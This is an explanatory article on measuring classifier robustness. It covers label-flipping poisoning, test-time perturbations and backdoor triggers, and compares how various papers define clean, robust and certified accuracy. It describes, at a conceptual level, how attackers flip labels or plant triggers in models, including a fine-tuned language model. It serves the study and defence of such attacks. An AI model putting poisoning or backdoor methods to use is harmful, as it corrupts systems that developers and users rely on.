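# Measuring robustness to training-label poisoning: clean-labelled test data and adversarial test perturbations

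## Poisoned training labels and perturbed test inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. In supervised learning, developers collect examples, attach the right category (the label) to each one, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the classifier until its outputs fit the labels. For example, to build a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, developers might gather 12,000 reviews and pay people to label them. They train the classifier on 10,000 of the reviews (the training set) and hold back the other 2,000 (the test set). They then run it on the test set and count how often its output matches the label. If it gets 1,840 of the 2,000 right, its accuracy is 92%. Because the test reviews weren't used in training, this figure estimates how well the classifier will do on new reviews.

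Someone who wants this classifier to fail can tamper with the labels before training or with the reviews it receives afterwards. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also classifies attacks mainly by stage, with poisoning during training and evasion during deployment. Both attacks can lower accuracy, but they call for different experiments, even though the resulting percentages look identical.

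### What each attacker may change

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can change, how much, and with what knowledge. In label poisoning, the attacker changes only the training labels. The text of every review stays the same, but some positive reviews are now labelled "negative" and some negative ones "positive". In a typical threat model, from *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024), the attacker may flip up to *k* labels anywhere in the training set, cannot change any input, and knows the training data, the algorithm and its settings. Other papers state this budget as a share of the training set, called the poisoning rate, instead of a number of labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) gives its attacker's budget both ways, as 1,500 flips in 50,000 examples and as 3%.

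The training set is a list of pairs (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), where each *x* is an input and each *y* its label. The attacker changes at most *k* of the labels, and the developer trains on the result. The attacker wants the changes that make the trained model err most often on correctly labelled cases. This is a nested problem, because evaluating each set of changes requires training a model or approximating that training. Flipping just ten of 10,000 labels can be done in more than 10³³ ways. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, reports that finding the best set of changes is NP-hard, so in practice attackers use heuristics.

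The attacker makes a feature perturbation after training, without changing the model. The attacker takes a test input *x* with correct label *y* and looks for a small change δ that makes the model give a wrong answer on *x* + δ. The budget limits the size of δ for each input, but usually not the number of inputs the attacker may alter.

A digital colour image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. A budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget is written as a fraction because researchers usually rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1, which turns a change of 8 into 8/255, or about 0.031. The maximum norm measures only the largest single change, so the attacker can change all the numbers at once, each in whichever direction does the most damage.

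*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for models that resist such attacks, limits the change to each number in an image to 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and to 4/255 for the larger images of ImageNet. It also has a track with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes. The two budgets are not interchangeable, because changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times what the second track allows.

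All these limits are meant to keep the true label unchanged. Croce and colleagues rely on thresholds small enough that a photograph of a frog, for example, should still show a frog after any permitted change. Text has no pixel values to adjust, and NIST points out that altered text must also keep its meaning. For the film reviews, a plausible limit would be to replace at most three words per review with near-synonyms.

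A trained classifier divides the space of possible inputs with a boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. A feature perturbation pushes a test input across this fixed boundary, so inputs already close to it are most at risk. Label poisoning moves the boundary rather than the test inputs. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, argue that it can therefore harm the classification of inputs far from the original boundary as well as those near it.

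### Four combinations of training labels and test inputs

An evaluator can train on correct or poisoned labels and test on unaltered or perturbed inputs, which makes four experiments. The accuracies below are invented. Poisoning here means that an attacker flips 2,500 of the 10,000 training labels (a 25% poisoning rate), and perturbation means that a second attacker may swap three words in each test review. The 2,000 test reviews have correct labels in all four experiments.

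| | Unaltered test reviews | Perturbed test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct training labels** | 92% | 70% |
| **Poisoned training labels** | 85% | 60% |

The 92% is the unpoisoned baseline, the accuracy with no attack on the training labels or the test inputs. The 85% directly below it is the accuracy after poisoning. The developers ran the same training method on the poisoned labels and tested the new model on the same 2,000 reviews, so the poisoning lowered accuracy by 7 points. Readers need the baseline to interpret the 85%, because a method that reached only 86% on correct labels would have lost just 1 point.

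The 70%, to the right of the baseline, is accuracy under perturbation. The developers took the model that scored 92% and, without retraining it, let an attacker rewrite the test reviews. The model then misclassified 440 reviews that it had previously classified correctly. Bal and colleagues use "robust accuracy" for figures like the 85%, while Croce and colleagues use it for figures like the 70%.

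In the last cell, the training labels are poisoned and the test reviews are rewritten. If the two effects added up, accuracy would be 92 − 7 − 22 = 63%. The invented result is 60%, so combining the attacks lowers accuracy by a further 3 points. Calculating that difference requires all four cells. The 60% alone would not show whether the labels or the rewritten reviews caused most of the drop.

Published results give a sense of scale for the invented ones. Bal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on IMDB film reviews and flipped the labels of the training reviews that most influenced the model. Accuracy on correctly labelled test reviews was 91.1% with no poison, 86.1% at a poisoning rate of 25% and 77.2% at 40%. For perturbed inputs, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The most robust scores 93.6% on unaltered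 images and 75.28% under attack at 8/255, and the averages across all 98 are 87.49% and 53.44%. Developers trained all of these models specifically to withstand perturbations, so the scores under attack are higher than an ordinary model would get in the top-right cell. The two sets of results don't show which attack is worse, because poisoning is measured as a share of labels and perturbation as a change in pixel values.

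Every figure outside the baseline cell also depends on which attack the evaluator ran. A more damaging choice of 2,500 labels might lower the 85% further, and a stronger attack on the reviews might lower the 70%. Croce and colleagues would call the 70% an upper bound, because an attack can miss a harmful change to a review even when one exists.

Of the familiar attacks, the backdoor attack is closest to the fourth cell. The attacker poisons training examples so that the model learns to associate a trigger, such as a small patch in an image, with a class the attacker chooses, and later adds the trigger to the inputs they want misclassified. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Most of them also alter training inputs, but the attacker in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* plants the backdoor only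 by flipping 1,500 labels, leaving every training image unchanged.

A trigger still differs from the perturbations in the right-hand column. The attacker sets it in advance and it works because of the poisoned training data, whereas a feature perturbation exploits weaknesses that a model has even after training on unpoisoned data. So researchers score backdoors by attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen test cases on which the model gives the output the attacker wants.

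### Why the poison stays out of the test set

The experiment tests on correct labels because the developers want a classifier that can tell whether a reviewer liked a film. Tampering with old training labels doesn't change what future reviewers think. It can affect predictions about their reviews only through the trained model. The experiment therefore poisons the training labels and leaves everything else unchanged, including the test labels used to score the model.

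Suppose an attacker relabels every positive review of one director's films as negative in the training set, and the classifier learns this pattern. If the test labels are altered in the same way, the classifier's resulting errors count as correct, so the score doesn't reflect the damage. A classifier that resisted the attack would be marked wrong for labelling those reviews correctly. Random flips in the test labels also distort the score, since a classifier that judged every review correctly would score 75% if a quarter of the labels were flipped.

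Cinà and colleagues define an indiscriminate poisoning attack as one that maximises the model's error on clean test samples. Accuracy on a clean-labelled test set (held-out, unaltered inputs with labels the evaluator takes to be correct) therefore directly measures this attacker's success.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of two standard collections. They trained a baseline model on the correct labels, retrained on the same images with 5, 10 and 20% of the labels wrong, and scored every version on the same untouched test set.

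The rule also applies to systems that do no new training. A tabular foundation model uses a table of labelled rows, supplied at prediction time, to label a new row. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes an attack that relabels some of the malicious rows in that table as benign without changing their feature values. The paper measures the harm by clean test accuracy as the poisoned share grows.

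Researchers have clean test labels because they did the poisoning themselves and kept the originals. The victim of a real attack may have no clean labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, for example, assumes a defender with no trusted held-out data and no sign that an attack took place. NIST says that monitoring standard performance measures will usually expose poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance, which is true as long as the monitoring uses labels the attacker did not tamper with. Even then, the discovery may come late, because the victim has already paid for the training run by the time abnormal test errors appear, as *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) observes.

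### Random noise, altered inputs and "clean-label" poisoning

Random label noise is accidental error in the training labels, such as when annotators get tired or misread sarcasm. Researchers usually simulate it by changing the labels of randomly chosen examples. In label poisoning, an attacker corrupts labels on purpose and can pick the ones that matter most. The two can do very different amounts of harm even when the same fraction of labels is wrong, and Cinà and colleagues cite work in which random flips did far less damage than the most harmful choice of flips.

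The literature does not consistently distinguish label-flipping attacks from label noise. Khan and Abusaqer call their procedure a label-flipping attack, but they select examples uniformly at random and give each a randomly chosen wrong label. This produces the same kind of training set as an annotator's random mistakes, so the result is evidence about noise. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), an early study by Biggio and colleagues in 2011 tried both random and adversarially chosen flips on support vector machines, a classical type of classifier. To tell which kind a paper tests, readers need to check how the labels to flip were chosen.

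An attacker can also poison the training inputs, for example by inserting new examples or editing the text of existing reviews before training. In one version, confusingly named clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters training inputs but the labels stay correct. Surveys such as *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contrast this with "dirty-label" poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the labels. Clean-label poisoning is realistic wherever outsiders supply the data and someone else labels it. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software assigns the labels.

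*Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) describes the usual threat model. The attacker picks one test input for the model to misclassify, then makes changes too small for a person to notice to a few training images, perhaps 1% of the set, and leaves their labels as they are. After training, the model misclassifies the chosen input, which the attacker has not altered, and behaves normally on the rest of the test set. Each change to a training image is limited by a norm bound of the same form as the 8/255 above, so such a bound in a paper does not by itself show that the attack happens at test time.

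Authors disagree about which kind of poisoning is harder to detect. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on a method for cleaning poisoned data, calls clean-label attacks stealthier because each poisoned example agrees with its label. Bal and colleagues consider label poisoning particularly hard to detect because the inputs show no trace of it. Both can be right, depending on how the data is checked. A person who reads a glowing review marked "negative" will notice the wrong label, but an automated scan for strange-looking inputs will not flag the review.

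In a "clean-label" attack, the poisoned training examples have correct labels, so a training set can be poisoned even if every label in it is correct. The grid above has no place for such an attack because its rows distinguish only correct training labels from corrupted ones. The term "clean-labelled test set" refers to the data evaluators use to test the finished model, whichever kind of poisoning was used.

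## What papers mean by clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Bal and colleagues use "robust accuracy" for the accuracy after poisoning, which is 85% in the grid above. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) would call it "clean test accuracy", because the test data is clean. Both papers study attackers who change only training labels, so these are two names for the same measurement.

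The attacker in Bal and colleagues' paper wants to lower clean accuracy, so a fall from 92% to 85% would be a success. The attacker in Jha and colleagues' paper plants a backdoor and wants clean accuracy to stay high so that the developer notices nothing. For that attacker, the same fall would risk discovery.

Bal and colleagues use "clean accuracy" for the 92% measured with correct labels in both training and testing. A reader who compares this figure with the clean accuracy in a backdoor paper is therefore comparing a model trained on correct labels with one trained on poisoned data.

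Research on perturbed inputs uses both terms differently. Croce and colleagues and Bunzel use them in settings without poisoning. Clean accuracy is a model's score on unaltered test inputs, and robust accuracy is the same model's score when an attacker perturbs those inputs. The model normally has a defence, usually adversarial training, in which the developer trains it on inputs that an attack has altered. Croce and colleagues also call clean accuracy "standard accuracy" on their leaderboard.

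The table below adds the definitions from four more papers. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 20 backdoor attacks and 32 defences. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in language models. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives mathematical guarantees against backdoors, and *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) gives them against label flips.

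| The paper's term | Training data | Test inputs | Test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bal and colleagues: clean accuracy | Correct labels | Unaltered | Correct |
| Bal and colleagues: robust accuracy | Poisoned labels | Unaltered | Correct |
| Croce and colleagues, Bunzel: standard or clean accuracy | Not poisoned; usually adversarial training | Unaltered | Correct |
| Croce and colleagues, Bunzel: robust accuracy | The same | Perturbed | Correct |
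| Jha and colleagues: clean test accuracy | Poisoned labels, unaltered images | Unaltered | Correct |
| Jha and colleagues: poison test accuracy | The same | With trigger | The attacker's target class |
| Wu and colleagues: clean accuracy (C-Acc) | Backdoored | Unaltered | Correct |
| Wu and colleagues: attack success rate (ASR) | Backdoored | With trigger | The attacker's target class |
| Wu and colleagues: robust accuracy (R-Acc) | Backdoored | With trigger | The original, correct class |
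| Zeng and colleagues: clean accuracy (CACC) | Backdoored | Unaltered | Correct |
| Weber and colleagues: benign accuracy | Backdoored | Unaltered | Correct |
| Weber and colleagues: empirical robust accuracy | Backdoored | With trigger, only those that fooled the undefended model | Correct |
| Weber and colleagues: certified accuracy | Backdoored | The same subset | Correct, with a proof that the backdoor did not change the prediction |
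| Rosenfeld and colleagues: non-robust accuracy | Labels as supplied | Unaltered | Correct |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues: certified test set accuracy at *r* flips | Labels as supplied | Unaltered | Correct, with a proof that no *r* flips would change the prediction |

### Robust accuracy when the inputs are perturbed

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy more strictly than the table can show. Let Δ be the set of changes the attacker may make, for example all changes of at most 8/255 to each number in an image. For a classifier *f* and *n* test inputs *x*ᵢ with correct labels *y*ᵢ,

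robust accuracy = (number of inputs *i* with *f*(*x*ᵢ + δ) = *y*ᵢ for every δ in Δ) / *n*.

An input counts as a failure if any change in Δ makes the model misclassify it. A published robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so the leaderboard has one column for the score under its standard attacks and another for the lowest score any attack has achieved so far.

The same paper also uses "robust accuracy" where there is no attacker. One of its tracks covers common corruptions, changes such as blur that can happen to a photograph naturally, and the score there is the average accuracy over types and severities of corruption. If a model classifies an image correctly under nine of ten corruptions, the image counts as 0.9 in the average. If an attacker could choose among those ten changes, the image would count as 0, because the attacker would choose the one that the model gets wrong.

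### Scores on inputs that carry a trigger

In backdoor research, "robust accuracy" usually means accuracy on inputs that contain the attacker's trigger. Suppose an attacker wants the review classifier to label any review containing the phrase "on a rainy Tuesday" as positive. The evaluator inserts the phrase into 1,000 negative test reviews, and the classifier labels 950 of them positive, so the attack success rate is 95%. Wu and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of these reviews that the classifier still assigns to their original class, which here is 5%.

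These shares always add up to 100% when there are two classes, but they can add up to less when there are more, because the model may predict a class that is neither the original nor the attacker's. If a defence for a ten-class model brings the attack success rate down to 10% and robust accuracy up to 70%, the remaining 20% of triggered inputs get some other wrong answer. Reporting only the attack success rate would make this defence look better than it is. Wu and colleagues use the missing share to measure how well a defence restores correct predictions, and found that this share grew with the number of classes in their four image datasets.

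Jha and colleagues use "poison test accuracy" to mean attack success rate, which is how often the model outputs the target class on triggered images. A poison test accuracy of 99% therefore means that the attack almost always works on the images tested. They compute it on a chosen subset of the test set. The choice of subset affects the score because an image that already belongs to the target class would count as a success even on a model with no backdoor.

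Weber and colleagues count correct answers, as Wu and colleagues do, but only on the triggered inputs for which the attack succeeded against the undefended model. If the attack succeeds on 600 of 1,000 triggered images, and a defended model then gets 240 of those 600 and 360 of the other 400 right, its robust accuracy is 40% by Weber and colleagues' definition and 60% by Wu and colleagues'. The undefended model necessarily scores 0% by Weber and colleagues' definition, because the evaluator has removed every triggered input it might have got right, so a large improvement over 0% is partly a result of how the test set was built.

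Certified accuracy, unlike all of these, requires a proof as well as a correct answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues report it as a curve, with one value for each number of flips *r*. If their method classified 1,800 of 2,000 test reviews correctly and could prove for 1,500 of those that no 20 training-label flips would have changed the answer, its certified accuracy at 20 flips would be 75%. Its ordinary test accuracy would be 90%, which equals its certified accuracy at zero flips. They call this ordinary test accuracy "non-robust accuracy", even though it is measured on their robust method.

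Calculating the 75% doesn't require flipping any labels. The proof also allows the attacker to pick a different 20 labels for each test review, whereas a real attacker must choose one poisoned training set. The certified figure is therefore a lower bound on accuracy after poisoning with 20 flips, and it should not share a column with accuracy measured after poisoning.

### What a defence costs and what poisoning costs

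A developer choosing a defence needs to know how much accuracy it gives up when nobody attacks, and how much poisoning takes away once the defence is in place. Both can be measured on the same clean-labelled test set:

- cost of the defence = undefended accuracy on correct training labels − defended accuracy on correct training labels;
- cost of poisoning = defended accuracy on correct training labels − defended accuracy on poisoned training labels.

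An experiment by Bal and colleagues shows why one number isn't enough. They trained support vector machines on a synthetic dataset of 2,000 points, including a plain model and one with a defence called LS-SVM, which relabels training points whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours. With correct training labels, the plain model's accuracy was 96.8% and LS-SVM's was 88.1%, so the defence lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. After an attacker flipped 10% of the labels, the plain model fell 6.8 points to 90.0%, while LS-SVM rose 1.3 points to 89.4%, still slightly below the plain model. If the paper had reported only the loss from poisoning, LS-SVM would have looked clearly better.

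In Bal and colleagues' terms, LS-SVM's robust accuracy here was higher than its clean accuracy. This is possible because their robust accuracy comes from a second training run, on poisoned data, which can produce a more accurate model than the first. It cannot happen under Croce and colleagues' definition, because the attacker may leave inputs unchanged, so any input the model gets wrong unaltered also counts against its robust accuracy.

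Bunzel complains that papers on adversarial perturbations rarely report how much a defence lowers clean accuracy. They give the defended model's clean accuracy and robust accuracy, but not what an undefended model would have scored. In Bunzel's example, a paper reports 84% clean accuracy, and a company reading it can't tell whether the defence lowered that figure by 2 points, which might be acceptable, or by 10, which might make the model unusable.

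Bunzel therefore subtracted the clean accuracy of each defended model on the leaderboard from that of an undefended model. The gap depends heavily on which undefended model is the reference. For CIFAR-10 models built to resist changes of 8/255, the average gap is 12.0 points against the best undefended model, but 7.6 points against an undefended model of the same or a similar architecture. On ImageNet, the gaps are 17.9 and 8.5 points. Considering only undefended models that existed when each defended model came out hardly changes the gaps against the best model, since the best undefended models on CIFAR-10 date from as early as 2019.

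The comparison by architecture better isolates the accuracy lost to the defence itself, because the larger gap also includes the effect of a weaker architecture. But it requires the accuracy of an undefended model with the same architecture, which often hasn't been published. Bunzel had to use a related architecture for 94 of the 184 models he could match. Errors in the reference accuracy can also be large. One defended model appeared to beat its undefended counterpart by 21 points until Bunzel corrected the counterpart's accuracy.

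Papers on poisoning have the same difficulty. Rosenfeld and colleagues report that their method scores 94.5% in telling handwritten 1s from 7s, while an undefended classifier scores 99.1%. The 4.6-point gap reflects more than the protection, because the two classifiers also learn by different methods. They also ran their own classifier without the random label noise that produces the guarantee, and comparing against that run is a better way to measure how much accuracy is lost to the noise.

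Weber and colleagues compare their method with an undefended model on unaltered inputs, after training both on backdoored data. On CIFAR-10 with a one-pixel trigger, the undefended model scored 59.9% and theirs 56.7%. The defence therefore lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points with backdoored training data, and the drop may differ with clean training data.

Wu and colleagues' "defence effectiveness rate" also starts from a backdoored model. It combines the fall in attack success rate (ASR) after a defence with the fall in clean accuracy:

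DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2.

If a backdoored model has a clean accuracy of 91% and an attack success rate of 98%, and a defence changes these to 89% and 8%, the defence's rate is (0.90 − 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.94. The formula counts only the 2 points of accuracy lost during the defence. The same kind of network reaches 93.65% on CIFAR-10 in Wu and colleagues' normal training, so the total loss is 4.65 points, and the rate leaves out the 2.65 points lost before the defence began. A defence that changes neither accuracy nor attack success scores 0.5, so a value of 0.55 means almost no protection.

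A companion measure, the robust improvement rate, uses the rise in correct answers on triggered inputs instead of the fall in attack success. It has the same baseline, so it leaves out the same information. Readers can get that information from the unpoisoned accuracies, which Wu and colleagues print in a separate table.

### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers disagree on terminology. Bal and colleagues (2025) note that they use "robust accuracy" differently from perturbation studies. Bunzel (2026) uses the term as if it had only one meaning, and Zeng and colleagues (2026) do not use it for their main measures. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the score after label poisoning "clean test accuracy", although its attacker, like the one in Bal and colleagues' paper, aims to lower that score.

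In these papers, "clean" describes only the test data, except that Bal and colleagues also apply it to the training labels. This suggests that the narrower usage is more common, but there are too few papers here to establish that. "Robust" is less predictable. It can refer to poisoned labels, perturbed inputs or triggered inputs, so readers need to check each paper's definition.

### A form for reporting results

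An author can avoid the problem by stating the training condition, test condition, attack, attack budget and baseline with every score. The table lists these for two results from the previous section.

| | Film reviews, from Bal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 images, from Bunzel |
|---|---|---|
| Training condition | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on poisoned labels with no defence | Correct labels, training designed to resist perturbations |
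| Test condition | Unaltered reviews, correct labels | Perturbed images, correct labels |
| Attack | Flips the labels of the most influential training reviews | A standard set of four attacks on the finished model |
| Budget | 25% of training labels | 8/255 per number in the image |
| Baseline | 91.1%, same method trained on correct labels | 93.6%, same model on unaltered images; 99.5%, best undefended model |
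| Score | 86.1% | 75.28% |

Both scores could appear as "robust accuracy" in a summary. With the form filled in, nobody would subtract one from the other.

A defended model trained on poisoned labels needs two baselines for its accuracy, the defended method and the undefended method, both trained on correct labels. The gap between the poisoned model and the defended baseline shows the effect of poisoning, and the gap between the two baselines shows the effect of the defence.

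An attack success rate also needs a baseline, because an unpoisoned model may still assign some triggered inputs to the attacker's class. Zeng and colleagues checked this using the model's internal scores rather than its accuracy, measuring how far the score for the attacker's class rose relative to the score for the original class. In three attacks that changed both texts and labels, the trigger shifted this difference by 0.3 to 0.7 in an unpoisoned model and by 15 to 27 in a poisoned one, so the trigger alone explained very little of the effect.

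The training condition should also include when accuracy was measured. The 86.1% for film reviews is the accuracy at the end of training, but Bal and colleagues also report the highest accuracy during training, which was 88.3%. On their synthetic dataset, with 15% of labels flipped, the plain support vector machine peaked at 89.2% and finished at 82.3%. An evaluator with correct test labels can identify the peak afterwards, but a developer who has only the poisoned labels cannot reliably tell when to stop training, so the final figure is closer to what the developer would get.

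## Theory of accuracy measured on clean and on corrupted test labels

The true accuracy of a classifier *f* is the probability that it labels a new case correctly. Let *D* be the clean distribution, the source of new inputs with their correct labels. For the film reviews, drawing from *D* means picking a future review at random and finding out whether the reviewer really liked the film. Theorists usually work with the risk, which is the probability of an error:

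R(*f*) = P(*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*), with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *D*.

Accuracy is then A = 1 − R. Computing either number exactly would require every review anyone might write, so evaluators estimate both from a test set.

### Why the estimate is unbiased after poisoning

Suppose an evaluator draws *m* test cases from *D*, independently of each other and of everything that went into training. The trained model is fixed, and it gets each test case right with probability A. The expected number of correct answers is *m* × A, so the expected test accuracy is A, which means test accuracy is an unbiased estimate of A. This result doesn't depend on whether the training labels were correct, poisoned or random.

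The argument requires the test set to be independent of the trained model. If an attacker chooses which training labels to flip by checking which flips do the most damage on the test set, the model is tuned to fail on those cases, and its score will tend to be lower than its accuracy on new ones. The score will tend to be too high if a developer keeps the model from whichever training epoch (one pass through the training data) gave the best test score.

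An unbiased estimate still varies from one test set to the next. Its standard error is √(A(1 − A)/*m*), which for 90% accuracy and 10,000 test cases is √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. For the poisoned review classifier, which had 85% accuracy on 2,000 reviews, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points.

The two models were tested on the same reviews, so the standard error of the 7-point drop from 92% to 85% depends on how often exactly one model is right. If only the unpoisoned model is right on 170 reviews and only the poisoned model is right on 30, the standard error is about 0.7 points. Treating the scores as if they came from separate test sets would give a standard error of 1.0 points.

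These standard errors account only for variation from the choice of test cases. Training again with a different random starting point or a different draw of random flips produces a different model, whose accuracy may differ. Test accuracy is an unbiased estimate of the tested model's accuracy, so measuring how a 25% poisoning rate affects a training method requires several training runs.

### Random flips in the test labels

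Now suppose the test labels also contain random errors. There are *K* classes, each test label is wrong with probability *r*, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other *K* − 1 classes. The errors don't depend on the input or the model's prediction.

The model can agree with a test label in two ways. It can be right about a case whose label stayed correct, which has probability (1 − *r*)A. It can also be wrong about a case whose label flipped to the same wrong class. The model errs with probability 1 − A, the label flips with probability *r*, and the two wrong answers match one time in *K* − 1. Measured accuracy is therefore

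M = (1 − *r*)A + *r*(1 − A)/(*K* − 1).

With two classes and *r* = 0.2, this becomes M = 0.2 + 0.6A. A model with 95% accuracy on clean labels scores 77% on corrupted ones, and a model with 80% scores 68%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 9, but the better model still ranks first.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, used the two-class version of the formula, written in terms of errors. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, gave the version for any number of classes and tested it on MNIST handwritten digits with 36% of labels flipped. For ten classes at that rate, noisy accuracy M and clean accuracy A are related by M = 0.04 + 0.6A, so a perfect model would score 64% on the noisy labels. They plotted noisy accuracy against clean accuracy after every epoch, and the points lay almost exactly on the predicted line.

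The slope of that line is 1 − *rK*/(*K* − 1). It reaches zero at a flip rate of 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. At that rate, every model scores 1/*K* on average, and above it, better models get lower scores.

An evaluator who knows *r* can solve the formula for A and recover clean accuracy, but a small error in *r* can noticeably change the estimate. Suppose there are two classes and 25% of the test labels are flipped. A model with 95% clean accuracy then scores 72.5%, and an evaluator who assumes that 20% were flipped would estimate its clean accuracy as 87.5%.

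Noisy labels also make a test set's estimate of accuracy less precise. A score of 77% on 10,000 cases has a standard error of 0.42 points, which becomes 0.70 points of clean accuracy after dividing by the slope of 0.6. With correct labels, the standard error would have been 0.22 points. For a model this accurate, about 970 correctly labelled cases would give the same precision as 10,000 cases with a fifth of the labels flipped at random.

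### A relabelled region reverses the order

Flips that follow a pattern, like the relabelled films of one director in the earlier example, can even make the worse of two models score higher. Suppose horror-film reviews make up 20% of the data and the attacker reverses all their labels. The developers, unaware of this, then split the data into training and test sets, so both contain reversed labels.

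One model learns the poisoned labels. It misclassifies every review of a horror film and classifies all other reviews correctly, which gives it 80% accuracy on correct test labels. A second model resists the poisoning and scores 95% on the same labels, with its errors spread evenly over all films.

On the poisoned test labels, the first model scores 100%. The second scores 77%, because it gets credit for 95% of the untouched reviews (76% of the test set) and for the 5% of horror reviews it gets wrong (another 1%). A developer choosing by this test set would deploy the wrong model.

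| | Correct test labels | 20% of test labels flipped at random | All horror-film test labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model that learned the poison** | 80% | 68% | 100% |
| **Model that resisted** | 95% | 77% | 77% |

The resisting model scores 77% with either kind of flip because its errors are unrelated to which labels changed. Only the first model's score depends on the kind of flip, because its errors coincide with the attacker's flips.

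A short calculation covers both columns. With two classes, let *a* be a model's true accuracy on the cases whose test labels changed. Reversing those labels turns right answers into apparent errors and wrong answers into apparent successes, so M = A + *r*(1 − 2*a*). For two models,

M₁ − M₂ = (A₁ − A₂) − 2*r*(*a*₁ − *a*₂).

If the resisting model is model 1, the difference is 15 − 2 × 0.2 × 95 = −23 points, as in the table. When the flips are random, each model is equally accurate on flipped and unflipped cases, so *a* = A. The difference is then the clean gap times 1 − 2*r*, and the order can reverse only if more than half the labels are wrong.

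The region can be much smaller if the resisting model is good. If 5% of reviews are relabelled, a resisting model with a true accuracy of 99% scores 94.1% on the poisoned labels, while a model that reproduces those labels scores 100% despite a true accuracy of 95%.

A score well above 1 − *r* is a warning that the label errors follow a pattern, because no model's expected score can exceed 1 − *r* when labels are flipped at random. A developer who saw a score of 100% and knew that a fifth of the labels were wrong would recognise this. But a developer who doesn't know about the attack doesn't know *r* either, and would take the score as evidence of an excellent model.

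### When noisy labels still pick a good model

Developers often have no clean labels, but they still need to compare models and decide when to stop training. They usually do this on a validation set, which is data held out for making such choices before the final test. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove that a noisy validation set can work under three conditions. The chance of each wrong label must depend only on the true class, so a sarcastic review is no more likely to be mislabelled than a plain one of the same class. Within every class, the correct label must be more common than any single wrong one. The set of classifiers under consideration must include a perfect one.

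Under those conditions, the perfect classifier has the highest expected noisy accuracy. Chen and colleagues also show that any other classifier's clean error is at most its shortfall from the highest possible noisy accuracy, divided by the smallest margin in any class. A class's margin is the share of its labels that are correct minus the share taken by the most common wrong label.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that noisy accuracy ranks imperfect models in the same order as clean accuracy. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, and annotators mislabel 40% of the positive reviews but none of the negative ones. This noise meets the theorem's conditions, and a perfect classifier would have a noisy accuracy of 80%. Model 1 misclassifies 10% of the negative reviews and nothing else, so its clean accuracy is 95% and its noisy accuracy is 75%. Model 2 misclassifies 30% of the positive reviews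 and nothing else, so its clean accuracy is 85% and its noisy accuracy is 77%. Model 2 has the higher noisy accuracy because misclassifying a positive review lowers that score only slightly when 40% of positive reviews are mislabelled. Chen and colleagues' bound still holds. Model 2 falls 3 points short of 80%, and the smallest margin is 60% − 40% = 20 points, so its clean error is at most 3/0.2 = 15%.

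Toner and Storkey prove that only one kind of noise always keeps the best model in first place, for any set of models and any data. This noise, the random flipping in the formula above, has one error rate for all inputs and classes and spreads wrong labels equally over the other classes. It must also be class-preserving, meaning that the most likely label at every input is the same before and after the noise.

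For other class-preserving noise, the guarantee depends on the models. It holds if one of them is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no classifier could have lower clean risk, but Toner and Storkey consider this unlikely in ordinary training. It also holds if the flip rate varies between inputs but wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes, as long as the models' errors are uncorrelated with the noise. They doubt that it is safe to assume the errors are uncorrelated, since the models learned from data with the same noise.

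Early stopping with noisy validation labels worked better in Toner and Storkey's experiments than the theory would suggest. Early stopping means halting training when validation accuracy stops improving, before the model starts to memorise wrong labels. They trained neural networks on ten noisy image datasets with six loss functions, and compared stopping by noisy validation accuracy with stopping by clean validation accuracy. In 93% of the combinations, stopping by noisy accuracy did at least as well on clean test labels, or the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlapped.

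That criterion is easy to meet when results vary a lot between the three runs. On one variant of EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the noisy rule averaged 53.9% with a spread of 27.9 points, and the clean rule averaged 75.1%. These ranges overlap, so a difference of 21 points counts as agreement. But most of the other differences are small, and the overall finding doesn't depend on this case.

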